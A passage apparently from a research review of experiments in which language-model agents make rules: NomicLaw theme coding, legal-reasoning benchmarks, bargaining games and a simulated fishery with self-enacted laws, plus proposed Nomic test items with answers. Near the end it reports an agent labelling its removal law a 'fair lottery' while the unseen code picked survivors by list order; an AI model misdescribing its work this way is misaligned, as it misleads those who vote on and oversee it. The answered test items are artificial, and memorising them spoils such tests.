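| Harm | "prevents harm" | From under 10% to 40%, depending on the vignette | Rarely over 15% |
| Accountability | "requires oversight" | Up to nearly 20% | Under 10% |
| Consent | "requires opt-in" | 10–15% of reasons | Almost none |
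| Solidarity | "benefits society" | Under 5% | Almost none |
| Utility | "reduces cost" | Up to 7% | Almost none |
| Transparency | "must be explainable" | Up to 8% | Almost none |

In mixed groups, the themes varied with the vignette. Harm was the theme of 30–40% of the reasons in "Self-Driving Collision" but less than 10% in "Patterned Discrimination", while accountability was most common in "Social Graph Scanning". Hota and Jokinen describe this as sensitivity to context, but it may only be sensitivity to topic, since an agent that restated the facts of a collision would also write about harm. The coders could test how much of the variation comes from the subject alone by labeling a neutral summary of each vignette.

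Homogeneous groups varied much less from case to case. The same ten models wrote equal shares of the texts in both conditions, so the difference can't come from which models took part. The published logs could be used to check whether it arose during play. In round one, agents have no record to react to, so the first proposals should have about the same mix of themes in both conditions. If they do, and the themes diverge later, something about playing in the group caused the divergence, although it could still be the number of agents rather than the mixture of models. If the first proposals already differ, something other than playing in the group explains the difference.

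Legality was a less common theme in agents' justifications than in their proposals. The odds of a justification having this theme were 0.31 times those of a proposal in mixed groups, and 0.14 times in homogeneous ones. For harm, the figures were 2.78 and 2.64. Hota and Jokinen conclude that formal rationales are less "sticky" than appeals to risk. But a human parliament's bills and speeches would probably differ in the same way, because a rule is a command and a justification states its purpose. Hota and Jokinen also infer from an infinite odds ratio that agents in mixed groups always invoked solidarity in their justifications, but the ratio is infinite whenever no proposal has the theme, even if only one justification does.

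### Errors in the consistency table

Hota and Jokinen also compared the theme of each agent's proposal with the theme of its vote explanation in the same round. They report a match rate, the percentage of rounds in which the two themes were the same, and a change rate, the percentage in which they differed. The two rates must therefore add up to 100%, but DeepSeek-R1's add up to 120% in mixed groups (30.0% and 90.0%) and 59% in homogeneous ones (45.0% and 14.2%).

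The change rates can't be percentages of the rounds played. Gemma2's rate in mixed groups is listed as 91.0%, but no whole number of rounds out of 120 gives that figure. All ten rates for mixed groups are whole numbers, so they may be counts of rounds mislabelled as percentages. The rates for homogeneous groups are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if they were counts averaged over five agents that each played 20 rounds.

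On that reading, DeepSeek-R1 changed theme in 90 of 120 rounds (75%) in mixed groups and in 14.2 of 20 (71%) in homogeneous ones. The averages over all ten models would be 75% and 73%. Hota and Jokinen concluded from a "stark difference" between the two conditions that diversity prompts agents to reframe their arguments, but that difference would nearly disappear. The reading is only a guess, and it doesn't fully fix the table, since DeepSeek-R1's rates would then add up to 105% and 116%.

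The match rates do correspond to whole numbers of rounds, so they are the better column to use. They average 33% in mixed groups and 40% in homogeneous ones, though Llama2, Llama3 and Phi4 had lower rates in homogeneous groups. The difference in averages may mean little, because themes match more often by chance when one of them dominates. If justice were the theme of 70% of proposals and half of all vote explanations, 35% of pairs would match on justice alone, even if agents' proposals had no connection to their votes.

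A mismatch doesn't show that an agent changed its position either. Agents in the homogeneous Llama2 groups voted for their own proposals 87% of the time, but the themes of their proposals and explanations matched only 33% of the time. So in at least 54% of rounds, a Llama2 agent voted for its own rule but its explanation was labeled with a different theme.

### From citing fairness to reasoning legally

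Suppose one agent proposes that carmakers always pay for injuries, because that is fair to victims, and another proposes that pedestrians bear their own losses, because that is fair to carmakers. Both texts get the label for justice, although the rules are opposites. The label shows which value an agent named, but not whether that value supports the rule or whether the agent would have proposed something else if the facts had been different.

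The agents were making law, not applying it, so they could properly argue from fairness, whereas a judge who decided a case on fairness alone might be ignoring a statute. But a legislator's argument still has to connect fairness to what the rule would do. If carmakers always pay, for example, they may make their cars safer or stop selling them. An agent that considers such effects can get the same label as one that just adds "to ensure fairness" to its rule.

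Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, give direct evidence that models can name a legal authority without relying on it. They tested seven open-weight models, mostly from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which also supplied players for NomicLaw. They gave each model the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether there was a violation of Article 8, which protects private life, and then asked the same about Article 3, which prohibits torture. The models nearly always named the right article, as their instructions required, but their verdicts changed in only 31% to 59% of cases.

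An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, since the facts may violate neither article. Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test on confidentiality agreements, using only cases in which the correct answer changed with the clause. There were only twelve of these per model. The verdict changed in 50% to 67% of them, depending on the model, so at least one of the two answers was wrong in a third to a half of the cases. But the models didn't ignore the authority altogether, since in the human rights cases swapping the article changed the verdict more than twice as often as rewording the question did.

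### Does it matter whether the models understand law?

Hota and Jokinen don't claim that the models comprehend law. They cite the "Generative AI Paradox", the idea that a model may produce expert-quality text without understanding it, and warn that "statistical pattern-matching is not genuine legal reasoning". For this reason they want models to assist human drafters, not replace them. But they also write that their methods help distinguish mimicry from understanding. The theme labels can't do this, because a good imitation of an argument from fairness would get the same label as a real one.

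The opposing view is that we should assess competence by performance, whatever process produces it. We decide whether a judge is competent by looking at her decisions, without examining her brain, and checking whether they depend on what matters legally and on nothing else.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A general had been convicted of aiding war crimes, and the court had to decide whether his aid needed to have been "specifically directed" at the crimes. The precedent provided favoured upholding the conviction in half the versions and reversing it in the other half. The defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal, which should have made no legal difference. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o's decisions followed the precedent and showed no significant effect of sympathy.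 The human judges showed the opposite pattern. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction of a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while the judges did so only 40% of the time, although that figure comes from a handful of judges.

The judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy. If a justification that conceals the real cause of a decision proves a lack of legal understanding, these judges lacked it too. This is a serious problem for the argument that models lack legal understanding because their stated reasons are unreliable.

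But the study also shows how hard it is to agree on what good performance is. Law students in the same experiment followed precedent much as GPT-4o did, and few people would want law students as judges. Posner and Saran leave open whether following precedent strictly made the model a better or worse judge. The precedent wasn't binding, and they concede that remorse might bear on whether the defendant had a guilty mind.

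The reasons for a decision matter as well as its correctness, because people who lose a case need reasons they can challenge, and appeal courts use the reasons to find mistakes. Neither is possible if the stated reasons had nothing to do with the outcome. We can therefore judge an agent's justifications without first defining understanding. If the agent claims to favour a rule because of a certain fact or law, its choice should change when that fact or law changes.

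NomicLaw doesn't meet the performance standard either, since there are no correct answers to check its proposals against and nobody varied the facts. Votes measure one kind of performance, how a proposal fares with other models, but ten agents could unanimously adopt a rule that contradicts itself.

### What other tests show about the five abilities

NomicLaw tested none of the five abilities that Nomic calls for. Its agents never had to apply an adopted rule, judge an amendment's validity, resolve a conflict or interpret a disputed term, and nobody could check whether they foresaw what their rules would do. Other researchers have tested some of these abilities using tasks whose answers a program could check.

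Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language. Given a position and a move, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the next position exactly right 95.6% of the time. When asked to list all the legal moves, which is closer to judging validity, it got 83.9% of the lists exactly right overall, but only 15% in chess. When it worked through five moves in a row, 73.4% of its final positions were right, compared with the 80% expected if it made independent errors at the one-move rate. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, got 31% of single moves and 13% of five-move sequences right.

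Some of the mistakes would be particularly damaging in Nomic. Under the written rules of a game called *farmers*, players lose goods they already hold whenever they buy or grow another kind, because the game's author left out the rules that would preserve them. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when Świechowski and colleagues asked it whether the rules contained mistakes, but it simulated the game as if the missing rules were there. Nomic players often repeal rules that one would expect a game to have, so an agent that silently restores them is not following the rules in force.

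Statutes are harder to test because their application is often debatable. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a part of US bankruptcy law that can be encoded in a program. This law lets debtors protect some property from creditors, up to limits that depend on the kind of property and where the debtor has lived. On basic cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong items. On advanced cases, with more property and more moves between states, none of the 13 models scored above 0.63 on any task. GPT-5's score for finding the best combination of exemptions fell from 0.93 to 0.40. In a separate test, irrelevant facts and opinions hardly affected the strongest models on the simpler tasks but lowered their scores for finding the best combination. A model that can apply each rule separately may therefore still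 fail when many rules interact.

Models also make errors with exceptions to exceptions, such as a rule that players pay a tax unless they have fewer than 10 points, unless they also won the last round. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on rules with this structure. In March 2026 it answered 61 of 68 questions correctly. When they repeated the seven it had missed ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong. A prompt designed to fix the problem lowered overall accuracy from 90% to 65%, because the model then applied exceptions where it shouldn't have. By April, a model with the same name missed only about one question in 68. The three work for Aethis, which offers a rule engine as an alternative, so they have an interest in finding such failures, but they also reported the improvement.

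Scores like these go out of date quickly, and they depend on the test. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average score (0.747) of the general-purpose models on ChJGBench, a set of statutory-law tasks. General-purpose models did better than older models built for law, but they could still be weak on tasks that required precise legal knowledge.

None of this shows how well models interpret unclear rules. Servantez and colleagues deliberately left out standards such as "reasonably necessary" so that each question would have one right answer. Posner and Saran describe an experiment by Engel and McAdams, who asked GPT which objects count as vehicles under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Its answers agreed reasonably well with people's. That is encouraging for rules whose words have an ordinary meaning, but ordinary usage doesn't determine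 which group a "simple majority" refers to.

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) bears on whether models can foresee what rules allow. It simulated lawsuits under coded procedural rules and found that agents could combine valid moves into sequences that ran up an opponent's costs.

### Three test items with answers

Many questions about Suber's Initial Set have definite answers, so a researcher could use them to test several of these abilities. The following three use the game between Ruth, Omar, Lena and Piotr. For each question, a model would receive the full text of the rules and would have to give an answer and cite the rules that support it.

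In the first item, a mutable rule conflicts with an immutable one. Rule 113, which is immutable, always allows a player to forfeit. By majority vote, the players adopt a mutable Rule 312: "No player may forfeit during another player's turn. A player who proposes a rule about voting gains 2 points. This rule takes precedence over all other rules." On the next turn, Lena proposes a rule about voting and Omar wants to forfeit. Can Omar forfeit, and does Lena gain the points?

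Omar can forfeit, and Lena gains no points. Rule 312 conflicts with an immutable rule, so Rule 110 makes it "entirely void", including the sentence about points, which causes no conflict itself. Rule 312's claim to precedence doesn't save it, because Rule 211 gives effect to such claims only between rules of the same rank. A model that applies only the principle that immutable rules prevail would get the forfeit right but might still award the points.

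The next example involves an invalid amendment. Rule 106, also immutable, requires players to write proposals down before they vote. Omar proposes to amend it so that players can also make proposals orally, and all four players vote in favour. Can Ruth make an oral proposal on her turn?

She can't, because Rule 103 doesn't allow players to amend a rule while it is immutable, however many of them agree. A unanimous vote would have been enough to make Rule 106 mutable, but under Rule 109 the proposal would have had to say explicitly that it was doing so. The unanimous vote is there to mislead a model that has learned to associate unanimity with changing immutable rules.

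The last item concerns a proposal to lower the voting threshold for rule changes. During the first circuit, when Rule 203 still requires unanimity, Lena proposes to amend it so that three votes out of four are enough. Ruth, Omar and Lena vote in favour and Piotr votes against. Does the amendment pass?

The amendment fails, and Lena loses 10 points. The old threshold applies because a change can't take effect before the vote on it is complete (Rule 107). A model's reason matters as well as its answer, because it might reach the right result by wrongly assuming that a rule can't change itself. Rule 115 expressly permits such changes.

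These items cover applying rules, judging validity and resolving conflicts. Testing interpretation requires questions with more than one defensible answer, such as the one about a "simple majority", and a grader could give credit for finding both readings. To test foresight, a researcher could ask agents to predict a proposal's effects before the vote, then compare their predictions with what happens when the rule takes effect.

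### Changing the facts or the wording

A model could answer a single test item correctly by repeating a memorised phrase or guessing. A researcher can check for this by changing a fact that should alter the answer, or by changing the wording in ways that shouldn't. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests legal models with both kinds of change, using 8,000 cases based on fact patterns from criminal law.

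In the item about forfeiting, a small change to the facts or to Rule 312 reverses at least one of the answers:

| Version | Can Omar forfeit? | Does Lena gain 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 113 is immutable | Yes | No |
| The players have already made Rule 113 mutable, as Rule 309 | No | Yes |
| As above, but Rule 312 doesn't claim precedence | Yes | Yes |

In the second version both rules are mutable, so Rule 312's claim to precedence works. In the third, the older rule prevails on forfeiting because it has the lower number, but the rest of Rule 312 remains valid. A model that ignores the facts and always gives the same pair of answers can get only one version right. A model that guesses has a one in 64 chance of getting all six answers right, so it makes sense to give credit only when all six are correct.

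The threshold item can be reversed too. Once majority voting is in force, Lena proposes a return to unanimity. Her amendment passes by three votes to one, even though it would fail under the threshold it introduces. The next proposal with three votes out of four fails. A model that applies the new threshold too early would get both the original and the reversed amendment wrong.

A model that reasons from the rules should give the same answers when only the wording changes. To test this, a researcher could rename the players, paraphrase the rules or replace "mutable" and "immutable" with invented terms. Any new rule numbers would have to keep the same order, because Rule 211 uses the numbers to settle conflicts. When Świechowski and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in their games, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy over five moves fell from 73% to between 52% and 64%. Accuracy was lowest with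 ordinary but irrelevant words, such as "chair" and "forest", and highest with random strings. The familiar names had evidently helped the model, but it could still apply many of the rules without them.

Wording can also mislead without changing the law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes a question about a European fishing regulation that replaced earlier rules for some species but left herring under a separate regime. The altered version adds "UNIFORM" to the regulation's title and moves the provisions on herring elsewhere, which makes it look as if one regime covers every species. In the forfeiting item, the players could give Rule 312 the title "Fundamental Rights of Players", but the rule would still be mutable and void.

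Memory is a particular problem with Nomic, because Suber's rules have been in print since 1982 and may appear many times in a model's training data. Some versions should therefore change the Initial Set, for example by giving precedence to the higher number in Rule 211. With that change, Omar could no longer forfeit in the third version of the forfeiting item. A model that still let him forfeit would probably be answering from its memory of the usual rules.

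Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, each version would need several runs. If a model changes its answer about as often when only the wording changes as when a decisive fact changes, its answers don't depend on that fact as they should. Running these items on NomicLaw's ten models would also help interpret their wins. If Llama3, which hardly ever won, answered as well as DeepSeek-R1, which won most often, skill at reasoning about rules probably wouldn't explain the gap in their wins.

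## How do model size and the voting rule affect rule-making?

A group of agents may adopt few rules because its members can't write good ones or because they refuse to pass bad ones. Peter Romero's *Scale-Dependent Collective Adaptation in Self-Amending LLM Societies* (May 2026) found that groups of mid-sized models changed Nomic's rules more effectively than groups of smaller or larger ones. The voting rule may explain part of that result. In bargaining experiments by Fuad Ali, outcomes depended heavily on how many votes a proposal needed to pass and on who decided which proposals went to a vote.

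### Mid-sized models changed the rules most

Romero compared models of several sizes from two families. According to PulseAugur's summary, small models made hardly any rules. Mid-sized models were the most effective at adopting rules, and they combined diverse amendments with "balanced consensus". Larger models tended towards restrictive voting or gridlock, especially in groups that mixed sizes. The summary omits the models' names and the voting threshold. It also gives no figures, so the mid-sized models' advantage could be large or slight.

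Such a peak could occur if larger models are better at writing valid amendments but also more likely to find fault with other agents' amendments. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for groups of five, in which the proposer always supports its own proposal and the other four agents vote independently.

| Model size | Turns with a valid proposal | Chance that each other agent approves | Rules adopted in 100 turns, unanimity | Rules adopted in 100 turns, majority |
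|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 95% | 16 | 20 |
| Medium | 70% | 90% | 46 | 70 |
| Large | 95% | 60% | 12 | 78 |

Under unanimity, the medium-sized models adopt almost four times as many rules as the large ones. Under majority rule, with the same agents and proposals, the large models adopt the most. A researcher could check for this effect of the voting rule by recounting the recorded votes under the other threshold. This would only be a first check, since agents may propose different rules when they need only a majority. A total for a whole game could also hide the effect, because Nomic itself switches from unanimity to majority voting after two circuits.

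The invented numbers don't explain why mixed groups had more trouble. With two medium-sized and two large voters, 29% of valid proposals would pass unanimously, compared with 66% for four medium-sized voters and 13% for four large ones. But these figures assume that votes are independent, and copies of one model tend to like the same rules. If four large voters always voted alike, 60% of valid proposals would pass unanimously. Mixing sizes probably makes votes less alike, which can make unanimity rarer even if no member becomes stricter. Bertalanič and Fortuna's results give this some support, though they mixed model families, not sizes.

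The scoring could also cause gridlock, if Romero kept Suber's. While Nomic requires unanimity, a single vote against a proposal makes the proposer lose 10 points, with no penalty for the voter. An agent that only wants to reach 100 points before the others therefore has a reason to veto everything. If all the agents do this, each loses an average of 6.5 points per turn, including the points from the die roll, and nobody approaches 100. Once a majority is enough, Rule 204 also awards points to players who vote against a proposal that passes. Larger models might therefore vote restrictively because they understand the scoring better than small ones do. Running the same groups without points would help show whether the scoring or caution about the rules themselves explains their votes.

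### Is adopting more rules better lawmaking?

The number of rules a group adopts is a poor measure of how well it makes law. Agora's players, for example, later repealed most of theirs. In Rehm's fishery, groups under a dictator enacted slightly fewer laws than groups under majority rule (3.27 per run versus 3.73), but 15.0% of them survived intact, compared with 2.5%.

Variety has the same weakness. A group that doubles the points for a successful proposal, then halves them, then abolishes them has adopted three different amendments, but it may only be correcting its own mistakes.

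Counting rule changes is still somewhat useful. The Initial Set has deliberately dull scoring and several gaps that a careful player would want to fix, so a group that finishes a long game with all 29 rules untouched has probably missed some easy improvements. Refusing a bad amendment shows good judgement, but an agent that refuses every amendment isn't judging them on their merits.

A researcher could tell these cases apart by planting proposals whose merits are clear in advance. Ten might repair known gaps, for example by defining "simple majority", and ten might be plainly bad, such as a gift of 50 points to whoever proposed the rule. Each group's score would be its adoption rate for repairs minus its adoption rate for bad proposals. A group that adopts all ten repairs and eight bad proposals would pass 18 rules but score only 20 percentage points, while a group that adopts eight repairs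 and one bad proposal would pass nine rules and score 70. A group that passes everything or nothing would score zero.

### Majority rule and unanimity in Ali's games

A refusal is easier to judge when everyone's gains and losses are known. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of a model each represented a different group and were told to get the best payoff for that group. One copy, the agenda setter, chose the only plan that went to a final vote. If the plan failed, each group received a fixed fallback payoff.

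OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 18 of these games, each under both majority rule and unanimity and each with eight possible plans. In six games the groups' interests aligned. In the other 12 they conflicted, but exactly one plan would have left all three groups better off than the fallback. The agenda setter made an opening offer, the other two representatives made counteroffers, and the agenda setter then made a final offer. Ali ran this last stage twice, once with and once without the messages that accompanied the earlier offers, so the conflict games produced 24 final offers under each voting rule.

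Under majority rule, the representatives passed 15 of the 24, and each left one group worse off than under the fallback. Under unanimity, they passed only two, and both benefited everyone. When interests aligned, the representatives always agreed on the best plan under either rule.

Two representatives can outvote a third under majority rule, so the 15 harmful deals are unsurprising. The low number of agreements under unanimity is more surprising, because every game contained a plan that all three groups had reason to accept. That plan passed both times it came to a final vote, so vetoes don't explain the low number. In the other 22 cases, the agenda setter never offered it, and the other representatives hadn't named it in any of their 24 counteroffers. An agenda setter choosing at random among the eight plans would have offered it about three times in 24, so GPT-4.1 did no better than chance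 at finding it.

Ali also recounted the majority-rule votes with a threshold of three votes, which would have blocked all 15 harmful deals. The recount holds the offers fixed, whereas agenda setters in the actual unanimity games knew they needed every vote and could have changed their offers. Even so, they rarely reached the compromise.

The models could find the compromise more often with help. Ali used the records of these games to ask for new final offers, telling the agenda setter how many groups each plan would benefit and that it should expect groups to vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, GPT-4.1 offered the compromise nine times with this help and once without it. Nobody voted on the new offers, but the model evidently could choose the compromise once it had a count of likely supporters. Because the test covered only 12 conflict games and one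 model, the exact rates are less informative than the overall increase.

### A deal that never reached the ballot

Ali's later games used an open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and only four plans. The group that stood to lose from the agenda setter's favourite plan could first make a non-binding public request. The payoffs below come from one game, in which A's representative made the only offer and B's representative made the request.

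| Plan | A | B | C | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, which B requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| P2, which A offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| P3, the fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

B asked for P1, which would have put A 10 points above the fallback, B 16 and C 18. A offered P2 instead, and A and C voted for it. B would have lost nine points under P2 and voted against it. The rule required unanimity, so all three groups got the fallback. As Ali points out, a record of the votes would show only that B blocked a deal, even though B had asked for one that all three had reason to accept.

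A's choice was bad even for A. P4 would have given A six points more than B's request and still left B and C better off than under the fallback. Compared with the fallback, A would have gained 36 points from P2 and 16 from P4. So if A could count on P4 passing, choosing P2 made sense only if B was more than 44% likely to vote for it. In Ali's two experiments with Qwen, the group that stood to lose voted against all 165 offers of this kind.

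We can use the same payoffs to separate the effect of the voting threshold from the effect of controlling the agenda. Suppose each group votes for a plan if and only if it gains from the plan, and the proposer foresees this. The best offer for each group is then as follows.

| Who makes the only offer | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| A | P2 | P4 |
| B | P1 | P1 |
| C | P2 | P1 |

Under majority rule, B ends up with 33 points unless B makes the offer. Under unanimity, B's veto protects it from a loss, and it always does better than the fallback. How much better depends on who makes the offer. B gets 47 points if A does and 58 if B or C does.

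Unanimity isn't necessarily better for the three groups taken together. P2 has the highest total payoff, 181 points, against 169 for P1 and 125 for the fallback. B's veto left B nine points better off and A and C 65 points worse off between them. If A could give B 10 points to accept P2, all three groups would do better than under the fallback, and A would have 67 points, more than under P1 or P4. Ali's games don't allow such transfers, but Nomic players can legalise them, as Agora's players did within three weeks. Whether a deal that hurts one group is a failure therefore depends partly on whether the winners can compensate the loser.

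### Showing the proposer who would gain

To test whether proposers overlook the other groups' gains, Ali gave two copies of Qwen the same offer to make in each of 60 new games. Both saw all the payoffs, B's request and a reminder that the offer needed three votes. One copy also saw the last column of the payoff table, which gives the number of groups that would gain from each plan. The voters never saw that column.

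A deal that benefited everyone passed in 6 of 60 games when the proposer didn't have the counts and in 31 of 60 when it did, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games such a deal passed only with the counts, and in one game it passed only without them. In an earlier set of 60 games, the number rose from 1 to 37, but there the reminder about needing three votes went to the proposer with the counts and not to the one without them, so only the later experiment isolates the effect of the counts.

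The counts contain no new information, since anyone can work them out from the payoffs. Qwen had also passed a screening test in which it picked its own group's best plan 11 times out of 12 and voted correctly in all 12 cases where its vote decided the outcome. It could read the table and vote sensibly, but as a proposer it usually did not take into account how the others would vote.

Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer picking at random would offer one of them about 30 times in 60. The counts raised Qwen from far below that level only to about that level. Its choices still weren't random, though. Without the counts, it made 54 offers that would have harmed one group, and with them it still made 29, about twice the 15 expected from a random choice. In the game with A, B and C, the proposer made the same doomed offer even when it had information showing that P2 would benefit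 only two groups.

Putting the other group's request to the vote would have worked better than either, because in all 60 games that group asked for a plan that benefited everyone. A selfish proposer that predicted the votes correctly would have chosen the other compromise, which benefited it more. With the counts, Qwen chose the other group's request 17 times and the other compromise 14 times. Ali cautions that Qwen may have just picked a plan marked with a three, without predicting any votes.

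Every representative in these games ran the same model, and Ali tested the counts with real votes only under unanimity. Under majority rule, a proposer with the counts might offer P2 more confidently, since two supporters would be enough to pass it.

### Who controls the agenda in Nomic?

Ali's agenda setter makes one offer, and then the game ends. In Nomic, the turn to propose rotates among the players, so if A ignored B's request, B could propose P1 itself a turn later. A would gain 10 points by accepting, but it might instead veto P1 and wait for its next turn to propose P4. B might then veto P4 for the same reason. Two players can deadlock even though both prefer either plan to nothing. Ali cites experiments with people in which unanimity could delay agreement and the procedure for making offers could change who benefited.

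NomicLaw removes control of the agenda in a different way, by putting every agent's proposal on the ballot, but it gives nobody a veto. If A, B and C each proposed and voted for their favourite plan, P2 would win by two votes to one and B would lose nine points. Having a compromise on the ballot does not protect B if the other two prefer another plan.

A Nomic group that can't agree might want to lower the voting threshold, but under unanimity that change also needs every vote. In this example, B would be right to refuse, because majority rule would leave B with 33 points whenever A or C made the offer. An observer who saw only B's vote might mistake it for the restrictive voting that Romero found in larger models.

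To find the cause of a deadlock like this, a researcher could pause the game before each proposal and have copies of the agents vote on a range of possible changes, without adding the results to the record. If some change wins every copy's vote but nobody proposes it, the group has missed an agreement, as GPT-4.1 did in most of Ali's conflict games. If agents propose such changes and then vote them down, they may be holding out for better terms or trying to make a rival lose points. If no change wins every vote, the agents may really disagree, and a lower threshold would let a majority pass changes that hurt other players.

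## What changes when adopted rules take effect?

In GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulated fishery that Rehm published in September 2026, language models live under the laws they adopt, which can limit an agent's catch, take away its savings or expel it from the group. It is the fullest experiment of this kind so far. The laws may have helped when fish were plentiful, but they made almost no difference when the lake couldn't feed everyone. Agents often proposed expelling some members so that the rest could eat, then voted the proposals down.

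### The fishery and its fixed rules

Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each round's harvest double in number, up to the most the lake can hold:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = min(*C*ₜ₊₁, 2 × max(0, *S*ₜ − *H*ₜ))

Here *S* is the stock of fish, *C* the lake's capacity and *H* the total catch. If the lake holds 100 fish and the agents catch 50, the other 50 double and the lake is full again. If they catch 60, the next round starts with 80. Each agent needs seven fish a round and can make up a shortfall from its savings, but once those run out it starves and leaves the game.

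The game has three versions, which differ only in the lake's capacity.

| Version | Final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | What five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 35 |

The lake's capacity starts at 100 in every version and falls by up to 15 a round to its final level. In the duress version, the early surplus just covers the later shortage, so the agents have to save the surplus and waste none of it. Rehm designed the fatal scarcity version so that fishing alone could not keep all five agents alive, and the lake ends up producing 28 fish a round, exactly enough for four.

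In each round the agents harvest and discuss, and they may propose laws written as Python functions. If a law fails its trial run on a copy of the fishery, its author sees what went wrong and has two chances to repair it. The voters then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

The agents' laws can't create or destroy resources, overdraw the common treasury, remove the last agent, or reduce an agent's permitted catch plus savings below seven fish. The agents also can't change the majority requirement, which rules out self-amendment, though they can change who votes by expelling members.

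If an adopted law later breaks one of the limits, the program undoes the changes that break it and keeps the rest, whereas Nomic's Rule 110 would void the whole rule. One group running Mistral Small 4 adopted a relief law that added money to poor agents' accounts without taking it from the treasury. The mistake didn't show up in the trial run because no agent was poor at the time. The program would reverse the payment whenever an agent needed it.

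### Did the agents' laws help?

Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. Each model played every version five times with lawmaking and five times without. All the agents in a game ran the same model, and groups without lawmaking could still talk. The main measure was whether a group reached round 12 without anyone starving. Expulsions didn't count against it, so a group that expelled four members and fed the fifth counted as a success.

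| Version | Survival without starvation, no laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, 30 of 40 games succeeded with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without them. Rehm paired games that had the same model and random seed, and found 12 pairs in which only the group with laws succeeded and three in which only the group without them did. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time (*p* = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the *p*-value to .211, so the evidence that laws helped is weak.

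Much of the improvement also came from one model. Groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all five games without laws, usually by emptying the lake within three rounds, and succeeded in four of five with them. Excluding Haiku, the split is eight to three, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Groups running Mistral Small 4 succeeded once with laws and three times without them.

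### Proposed but not ratified

Rehm traces the failures under scarcity to ratification, the vote that turns a proposal into law. Across the three versions, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531 of them.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the preview naming someone | 16.9% | 1.6% |
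| Removal, with the preview naming nobody | 4.5% | 7.1% |

In Rehm's view, the agents wrote the laws that would have saved the group and then rejected them, but some of those rejections may have been good judgement. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 removal laws with a named victim would have expelled at least two agents, although a well-managed lake could feed four. An overfished lake feeds fewer, so some of these laws may have been necessary, but a voter could reasonably have wanted a milder one. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the votes, because agents that a law would have spared supported it only 18% of the time, compared with 6% for those it would have removed.

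Only one of the 91 passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it, and the preview showed that it would remove four of the five agents, including its author. Three of those four voted for it, while the agent that would remain voted against it. This was the only group under fatal scarcity that avoided starvation in the standard games. The author described the law in the code as a "fair lottery", but the code, which the voters never saw, sorted the agents by time in the game. All five had been there from the start, so the law kept whichever agent came first in the program's list.

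Rehm let one agent in each group enact laws alone. All 32 removal laws then took effect, but only six of 40 groups avoided starvation, which suggests that the vote was not the only obstacle. Qwen 3.5 122B provides the best support for Rehm's explanation. Under majority rule, its groups rejected all 50 of their removal laws and never avoided starvation, while four of its five groups under a dictator did avoid it. Even so, those five groups finished with an average of only 1.8 agents. The other two successful groups ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dictators running three other models also enacted removal laws, but none of their groups avoided starvation.

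Agents often voted against removal laws they had written themselves. Almost all of these laws selected agents by a general criterion, such as savings or time in the game, rather than by name, and the author then learned from the preview whom the law would remove. In the fatal-scarcity games with ordinary voting and no extended reasoning, authors supported 39 of the 59 laws that would remove only others, but 14 of the 74 that would remove the author too.

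More than half of these laws would therefore have removed their own author. An agent that foresaw this would probably have written a different law unless it was willing to be removed. Asking authors to predict what the preview would show could reveal whether they failed to foresee their removal or foresaw it and later changed their minds.

### Removing someone now or later

The higher pass rate for removals that named nobody might have come from differences between the laws or the groups. Rehm therefore ran a controlled replay with a law that one group had adopted. When the stock falls to a certain level, the law limits every agent to a subsistence catch and removes anyone whose last catch and savings total less than seven fish. In the replay, one agent had caught five fish and the others seven, so the removal clause always applied to the same agent.

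Rehm set the trigger either just above the current stock or below it, at ten fish. With the higher trigger, the removal happened at once and the preview named the agent. With the lower one, the preview listed no effects. The models approved the immediate removal 8.3% of the time and the deferred removal 54.7% of the time, and seven of the eight models approved the deferred removal more often. Deferral made much less difference in a harmless version that raised the agent's catch limit instead of removing it, with approval at 60.1% when immediate and 63.0% when deferred.

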